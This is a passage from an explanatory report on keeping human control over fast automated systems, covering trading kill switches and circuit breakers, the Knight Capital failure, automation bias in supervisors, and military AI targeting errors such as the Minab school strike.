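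Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Commanders could therefore loosen human control without changing the weapons. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither the draft nor the directive defines those levels.

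## Stock exchanges: automated trading with kill switches and timed halts

Officials still argue about how much human judgement an automatic weapon needs, but on stock exchanges that argument is largely over because computers now do most of the trading. Programs decide when to send most orders, the exchange's computers match them, and nobody approves individual trades. People kept the power to stop trading, and they exercise much of it through limits they set beforehand and computers enforce.

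Trading firms had a strong reason to automate. If two firms offer the same price for the same shares, the exchange usually serves whichever order arrived first, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each order loses to one that doesn't. A single bad trade also tends to cost little, but a faulty program can make thousands of them in the time a person takes to read one line on a screen.

### Four layers of limits

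The first check takes place inside the trading firm or its broker, where software compares each order with preset limits on size, price and the total amount the firm may risk before sending it. If the limit is 10,000 shares and a program tries to buy a million, the order never reaches the exchange. Like a railway interlocking, the software refuses unsafe requests but doesn't choose better ones.

The second layer is a kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. This helps when each order looks reasonable by itself but the program keeps sending them. The firm's staff can use it, and an exchange or broker with its own kill switch can do the same. Some kill switches also trigger automatically when losses or positions pass a limit.

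US exchanges also set a price band for each individual stock and refuse trades outside it. They keep recalculating the band around the stock's average price over the last few minutes. Its width depends on the stock and its price. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 percent, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

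An earlier rule, introduced in 2010, was cruder because it halted trading only after the bad trades had happened, whereas a band prevents them. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, the rule halted any stock in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, for five minutes after its price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes.

The last layer is the circuit breaker, which stops the whole market. US exchanges measure how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and several large trading and investment firms, describes three thresholds:

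| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Suppose the index closed yesterday at 6,000, making today's thresholds 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If the index falls to 5,580 at 11:00, trading in every US stock stops until 11:15. If it recovers to 5,700 and drops to 5,580 again at noon, trading continues, because the 7 percent halt can happen only once a day. A fall to 5,220 at 2:00 would stop trading for another 15 minutes. If the index first reached 5,220 at 3:30, trading would continue, but a fall to 4,800 at any time would close the market until the next day.

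Computers check the index once a second and send out the halt automatically. As a fall approaches 7 percent, the New York Stock Exchange opens a conference call with other exchanges and regulators, but nobody on the call has to approve the halt.

People choose the thresholds, and they have had trouble getting them right. Exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 percent. They set the thresholds in points rather than percentages, so as share prices rose over the next decade, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The lower threshold was 250 points in 1988, or 12 percent. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but that was only 4.5 percent, and it stopped trading on a day when the market had no serious shortage of buyers. The exchanges then moved to 10,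 20 and 30 percent. Those levels turned out to be too high in 2010, and the exchanges adopted the present ones in 2012.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

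The fault was in SMARS, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a setting in each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

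The failure unfolded like this, in New York time:

- From 27 July: a technician copies the new code to the SMARS servers in stages but misses one of the eight. Knight has no rule that a second person must check, and nobody notices.
- 8:01 a.m. on 1 August: an internal system starts sending emails that mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 to a group of staff before the market opens. Knight did not design these messages as alerts, and nobody acts on them.
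- 9:30: the market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly, while the eighth activates Power Peg and starts sending orders without end.
- Soon after the open: senior staff see large positions building up in an account that Knight uses for trades it cannot match to an order. The account holds positions from several sources, so they cannot quickly tell where these come from.
- While looking for the fault, staff remove the new code from the seven working servers. That activates Power Peg on those servers too.
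- About 10:15: Knight stops the orders.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million.

Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute

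and an earlier stop would have saved roughly this much:

| Time until Knight disconnects SMARS | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | None |

The actual savings were probably larger. Only one server was faulty at first, so the early minutes should have cost less than average, and a small unwanted position is usually cheaper to sell off than a large one.

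Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up. Unwanted positions accumulated at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account passed its limit almost immediately. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group elsewhere in the firm did have strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

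The people at Knight had more time to act than people in most of the systems described so far. They saw trouble near the open and had 45 minutes, longer than a president would have had to decide on a nuclear launch. They spent that time looking for the problem while the program kept trading. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, a technician would have had to decide alone to cut off a large broker's customers, perhaps over a minor error.

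The outer layers offered little protection. Knight was buying nearly as much as it was selling, so the overall market did not fall anywhere near a circuit-breaker threshold. Yet 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted the market access rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010, and most brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. The rule applies to brokers who connect to exchanges, for themselves or their customers. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that are clearly mistaken or duplicated. They must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

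Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm against the rule and concluded that it complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC distinguished from complying.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

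Knight, which had by then merged with a competitor, paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first time the SEC had enforced the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had lost in the accident, so the loss probably gave other firms a stronger reason to improve their controls.

### Kill switches after Knight

On 2 October 2012 the SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology, where much of the discussion was about kill switches at the exchanges. These would let an exchange cut off a faulty firm even if the firm's staff hesitated or their screens were wrong. An industry group proposed that exchanges monitor each firm's exposure, warn the firm as it neared a limit, and block its orders if it exceeded that limit.

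US exchanges have introduced kill switches, mostly as optional tools for trading firms and the firms that guarantee their trades. The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since January 2018, make them compulsory. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, on every exchange. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders and to halt trading when prices move sharply.

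The hard part is choosing what a limit should measure. Subtracting Knight's sales from its purchases gives an exposure of $350 million, but adding them gives $6.65 billion. A limit on the difference might have taken a long time to stop Knight. Each exchange also handles only part of a firm's trading, so a firm could stay within its limit on every exchange while its total was far too high. Only the firm or its guarantor can add up its trading across all exchanges, and Knight's total was late and inaccurate.

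### Positions left without a hedge

Trading firms object that a kill switch can create risk as well as remove it. Many of them hold positions that offset each other. Suppose a dealer sells $50 million of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and starts buying the underlying shares, so that it neither gains nor loses when the market moves. A kill switch stops its trading after it has bought $20 million of the shares. The dealer is exposed on the other $30 million, so it loses $600,000 if the market rises 2 percent.

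The damage can also spread, because the dealer was offering prices to other investors, who now have one fewer firm to trade with. On a turbulent day, several dealers might hit their limits at about the same time. As they stopped trading, prices would swing more and push other dealers over their limits.

Supporters of kill switches have three main replies. Exchanges can set limits far above a firm's normal trading and send warnings first, so a healthy firm almost never loses its connection. A switch can cover one program or one market instead of the whole firm. It can also block only the orders that would increase a firm's risk, so the firm can keep reducing its positions.

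The last of these is attractive but would be hard to apply in a case like Knight's, because somebody has to know which orders reduce the risk, and the firm's position data may have failed too. Knight's system sent many short sales without marking them as short. A complete stop followed by manual trades is safer then.

The objection is weak anyway when a program is running out of control. The dealer in the example has a $30 million gap that stays about the same size until somebody closes it, whereas Knight was adding almost $150 million of unwanted positions a minute. The objection is stronger when an exchange disconnects a solvent firm because a volatile market has pushed the firm over a badly chosen limit.

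### Five seconds in the flash crash

The fastest trading halts are fully automatic. Regulators later found that a large automated sale of S&P 500 futures set off a wave of selling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and traders use these to bet on the index or to protect themselves against changes in it. The Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

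The market-wide circuit breaker did nothing. Its first threshold was 10 percent at the time, and it did not apply after 2:30 anyway.

According to IFM (2011), a financial education institute, a smaller mechanism at the Chicago futures exchange did act, pausing trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at 2:45:28. The exchange's computers had detected that the waiting orders could set off a chain of automatic sales at ever lower prices. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The contract was at its lowest price of the day, and it began to recover when trading resumed.

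CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with starting the rally by giving traders time to offer new orders. CME is an interested party, and the timing is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a mechanism that reacts to extreme falls will often act near the bottom of one whether or not it causes the recovery. Figures that regulators' staff presented soon afterwards offer some independent support. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, though far fewer orders were waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

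Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to understand what is happening, so the pause mostly let other programs send new orders. People's role came earlier, when they designed the trigger.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Many kept falling after futures prices had started to recover, and some traded for as little as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, a remedy that missile crews and air traffic controllers do not have.

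Ten years later, in March 2020, staff at the same exchange halted futures by hand when they heard on the conference call that the stock market had reached the 7 percent threshold. This took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The delay did no obvious harm in a falling market, but it was about 12 times as long as the entire pause in 2010.

### The four halts of March 2020

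The 7 percent circuit breaker went off four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | S&P 500 reached −7% | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening bell, before most of the index's stocks had traded on their main exchange.

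The index fell further after every halt, but circuit breakers are not supposed to hold prices up. Supporters argue that a 15-minute halt gives brokers time to contact their clients, collect new instructions and ask for more money to cover losses, which they could not do in the milliseconds that automated trading allows.

By this standard, the MWCB Working Group judged the halts a success. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices were less volatile after the market reopened. The findings about stopping and restarting trading are solid, but the claim that the halts calmed the market is less certain, because nobody knows how those days would have gone without them and because the group consisted of exchanges and large firms assessing a system they helped run.

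*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a method designed to separate the effect of the halts from everything else. It found that prices became more volatile, and trading more expensive, immediately after trading resumed. But the halts also increased trading and brought buyers back, especially for the stocks that had fallen most. This suggests that the halts helped on balance, despite the few rough minutes that followed them.

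### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A circuit breaker might cause the panic it is meant to prevent. Someone who needs cash this afternoon has reason to sell when the market is down 6 percent, because a trading halt at 7 percent may leave them unable to. If enough people do this, their sales push the market to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. As prices in the model approach the threshold for a halt, they swing much more and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. They also found support for these predictions in market data. In an article for MIT Sloan, his business school, Hui Chen asked whether trading had needed to pause so often in 2020, when the economy was suffering a genuine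 shock.

Researchers at the exchanges' trade body, WFE, came to the opposite conclusion about March 2020, finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, partly on the grounds that the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to any threshold. That argument is not very convincing, since the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt, not where prices end up afterwards. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to trade beforehand.

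There is stronger evidence of a rush to sell when circuit breakers had a second threshold that closed the market for the day. On 27 October 1997, US trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. When it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second threshold, which ended the session. Many observers thought that the short distance between the two thresholds, and the fear of being unable to sell until the next day, had added to the selling.

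China repeated the mistake in January 2016 with a new circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 percent and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abandoned the system. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the system had failed to stabilise the market and had made prices slower to reflect the available information. They note that individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so the results may not apply to markets dominated by professionals.

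The layers can also affect one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few stocks that were rising towards their own price ceilings while the market collapsed. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of a market-wide halt.

Together, the studies suggest that a short halt does little harm and probably some good if the next threshold is well below the one that triggered it. The case against halts is stronger when they might leave people unable to trade for a long time. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that in 1987 France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers and also some of the largest losses. This comparison covers too few countries to show that the breakers caused the losses, but it is evidence against relying on them to prevent a crash.

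Halts also work badly when linked markets follow different rules. Before the early halts of March 2020, S&P 500 futures had already hit their overnight limit of 5 percent, while the threshold for shares was 7 percent. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver thought the halts had worked well but wanted the two markets to coordinate outside normal hours too, so that related prices would not drift apart. In October 2020 the futures exchange raised its overnight limit to 7 percent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before the end of a share halt, to give share traders a starting price.

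### Ten halts in Korea in 2026

The United States has halted trading market-wide on only five days since 1988, but South Korea has recently had many more halts. On 29 July 2026 the Korea Exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8 percent, its eighth circuit breaker of the year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The tenth came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Both halts followed heavy selling of technology shares by investors worried about AI spending.

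Ten halts in about ten months make the circuit breaker closer to a routine tool than a last resort. That frequency is not evidence of whether the breaker helped. Traders who have seen that a halt lasts only 20 minutes may have less reason to panic before the next one, or they may have become better at selling early.

Korea also has a narrower measure, the "sidecar", which restricts program trading but still allows ordinary orders. In October 2026 the exchange blocked programmed buy orders for five minutes after index futures rose 5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Korea Exchange Pauses Program Buy Orders as KOSPI 200 Futures Rise 5%*. Of the measures described here, the sidecar comes closest to giving people priority over machines, though only briefly.

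### AI trading agents

Ordinary trading programs follow rules that their designers wrote or fitted to past data. Regulators have begun to consider AI agents that could devise their own strategies. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that many AI agents might react to the same event in the same way and make a bad day worse. She asked whether markets would need safeguards like circuit breakers, or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does.

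These were questions for study rather than new rules. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that members of parliament had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank denied. The Bank is running simulated markets with the German central bank and an international research centre to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

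Most of the existing safeguards would not catch herding early. The market access rule and firms' kill switches deal with one firm at a time, and a hundred agents could sell at once while each stayed well within its own limits. Price bands and circuit breakers could still respond, but only after prices have moved.

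## How much control the supervising person really has

Breeden suspects that nobody can realistically approve everything an AI trading agent does. One response is to require approval only for the most important decisions. Sceptics doubt that this achieves much when the machine has already gathered and analysed the evidence and chosen an answer. A person with a few seconds to say yes or no may add little more than formal approval.

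Some of the cases so far suggest that a person supervising a time-critical system has little real control. Patriot operators accepted wrong classifications, and TCAS leaves pilots almost nothing to decide. But American officers took less than six minutes to dismiss a computer's report of a mass Soviet attack, so a short deadline does not always make a supervisor useless.

### Bainbridge's ironies

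The classic argument about supervisors comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by a London psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators whatever nobody knows how to automate. That usually includes taking over when the machine fails, for which automation prepares people badly:

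1. People who only watch stop practising. Their manual skills fade, and so does their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people best remember what they often use.
2. They have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.
3. They lack an up-to-date picture of the plant, a problem Fitts and colleagues had foreseen. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up.
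4. They cannot check the machine's decisions as it makes them, because it weighs more factors than they can, and faster.

Bainbridge called this last job an "impossible task". She also reported concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators of the most reliable machines might need the most expensive training, since they get the least practice. About three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

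Bainbridge's argument applies best to people who mostly watch. It applies less to an air traffic controller who resolves conflicts all day and so gets plenty of practice. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response rather than a person in charge. If engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of a failure would be too severe, she thought they should not build the plant.

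### Automation bias in controllers and cadets

Psychologists divide the errors of automation bias into commission (following wrong advice) and omission (missing what the machine does not flag).

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between simulated aircraft. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and with less mental effort. When the tool missed a conflict, they were worse at noticing it than when they worked without the tool.

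Such a tool can still be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers working alone notice 90 percent of conflicts. With the tool, they notice 98 percent of the conflicts it flags but only 60 percent of those it misses. If it flags a share *r* of all conflicts, it helps overall when

0.98*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*) > 0.90

which means that *r* must be above about 79 percent. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, asked whether a valid accuracy standard exists for the conflict probe in the FAA's en route computers.

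*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on AI in security decisions. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

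In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants each classified ten aircraft by wing and tail shape, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave their own answer first, then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

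| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all rounds | 44% | 45% |

The last row probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

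Even so, these people had only seconds to decide and mostly did not switch when the machine was wrong, which counts against the simplest version of the sceptical view. But they could see the aircraft for themselves and had committed to an answer before the advice arrived, which many real supervisors do not get to do. The cadets also started out better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

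Other recent studies disagree about which way people err. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, points to *Black Box Warfare*, an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust it, especially when a strike might kill many bystanders. By contrast, Defense One reports that researchers at Wharton found that users of language models scrutinise the answers less and less, and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong. Stakes and habit may explain the difference, since someone deciding on a single deadly strike has more reason to hesitate than someone who has already read many plausible answers that week.

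### Vigilance and skill loss

People get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called vigilance decline. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each half hour after that.

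Bainbridge concluded from such studies that an alarm should watch for rare faults. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and the Zurich controller did not know that his was missing on the night of the Überlingen collision. Real control rooms are less monotonous than Mackworth's dial, and the signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed rarely left their desks, but neither fact establishes how quickly they would have noticed a rare fault.

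Skill loss is the decline of an ability that people no longer use. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The result supports only part of Bainbridge's prediction that both kinds of skill would fade.

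In a newer study from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop.

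### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

An organisation can benefit from keeping a supervisor who controls very little. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that when such a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

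The Patriot tactical director, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, fits this pattern.

Operators are not always helpless. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case in which a crew rejected correct information from its computer. Blame can also shift from commanders to software, as it did in an IBTimes UK headline about the Iran war, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). But the article describes an unreleased review that reportedly also blamed old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths.

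### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, disclosed for CNN that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the war because of an AI error. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises what CNN's sources described:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot.
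2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error.

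The account depends on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so it is unclear which company, if any, should be held responsible.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That describes the analyst well but the officials less so, because they apparently learned only at the end that AI had been involved and until then were trusting a familiar kind of document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

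The officials also seem to have had far more than a few seconds. They lacked a reason to doubt the report, and they stopped the operation once they went back to the underlying intelligence.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while in March *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

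The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images from years before the attack showed a playground, dividing walls and separate entrances. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. Others later reviewed the building without updating the record.

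Much of this comes from officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not released by 26 November. They reportedly blamed rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI as well as the old record. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

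Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Maven recommended the school, since software can work as designed and still pass on a false record. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, Keating reports. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

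Anthropic refused to remove limits on using its model for autonomous weapons, and *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon later cancelled the company's contract. Such limits would not have stopped a system that recommends targets for people to approve.

It is hard to say how much the speed mattered. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps had earlier used Maven to do with 20 people what took over 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people on duty around the clock had reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, each target would have received

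20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes

of one person's time, compared with 48 hours for a staff of 2,000. The real staffing is not public, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. Outsiders have misjudged review times before. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender, which Kahn and colleagues consider probably wrong.

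At Minab, an extra hour would have helped a reviewer only if they had used it to look at recent images or ask the analysts who knew the site, because the same database would have led them to the same wrong answer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. If so, the military had lost much of the skill it needed to supervise the software before it arrived.

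### When supervision works

The sceptics are right that a supervisor who has only the machine's answer to go on has almost no control over its errors, even if they use their veto often. Suppose a machine proposes 200 targets and 10 are wrong. A supervisor who cannot tell which are wrong and refuses one in ten at random will stop, on average, one wrong target and 19 right ones.

Supervision has worked better where people had independent information and enough time to use it. They also needed authority to refuse without suffering for it, recent practice, and a safe state in which to leave things while they thought. These conditions can serve as a checklist:

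| Question | A case where the answer was yes | A case where it was no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supervisor check the machine against other evidence? | In 1979, officers compared NORAD's display with direct sensor data | At Minab, the analyst's note never reached the target database |
| Is there time to use that evidence? | A controller often has several minutes to resolve a conflict | After a TCAS instruction, a controller may have about ten seconds |
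| Can the supervisor refuse without paying for it? | Most signallers could switch off automatic route setting when they disliked its choices | One signaller let it make bad moves, because he would get the blame for any delay |
| Does the supervisor regularly practise the task? | Aegis crews use their system every day at sea | The Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator |
| Is it safe to do nothing for now? | A railway signal stays red | A warship that holds its fire may be hit |

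A safe default can make up for a shortage of time, but the supervising person still needs independent information, which extra time can't replace. Their formal authority is also easy to overestimate, because people who wrongly refuse are much easier to identify than people who approve too readily.

An organisation can test its supervisors by planting known errors in realistic exercises and counting how many they catch. These tests belong in a simulator. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A military that does not compare its strikes with what they hit cannot know how many errors its reviewers missed.

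## Which institutional features explain the resistance

Supervision works only if an organisation keeps providing training, spare time and second sources of information. Some organisations kept providing these after machines could act faster than people. What the five fields have in common may not explain why, because people kept some control in all of them, and the same features may be just as common in fields where people gave it up.

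After three books on how things go wrong in organisations, the sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted to study a "negative case" in which people "got things mostly right", and chose air traffic control, as she explains in Au's *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (2022). Studying a success can reveal how an organisation avoids disaster, but not whether organisations that failed were doing the same things, so Vaughan later compared the controllers with NASA.

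Explaining why people kept control requires a similar comparison with tasks that machines took over. Machines now give pilots instructions for avoiding a collision in the last half minute before impact, drive trains on closed metros and execute trades. They also shut down nuclear reactors, a task outside the five fields.

### Automatic reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor's chain reaction stops within seconds when control rods that absorb neutrons drop into the core. In American reactors, according to the NRC, the national nuclear regulator, sensors and logic circuits trigger the rods automatically to keep the fuel within its design limits. The fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so other equipment has to keep cooling it. The NRC's *Issue 27* records that by 1978 the agency was working on criteria for which safety actions had to be automatic and which operators could perform by hand.

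*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, calls for protection to start automatically if a fault can become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes. Operators should not need to do anything for roughly the first half hour after they learn of the problem in the control room. They may start a safety system themselves if they notice trouble before the sensors detect it, and they may repair one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is responding correctly.

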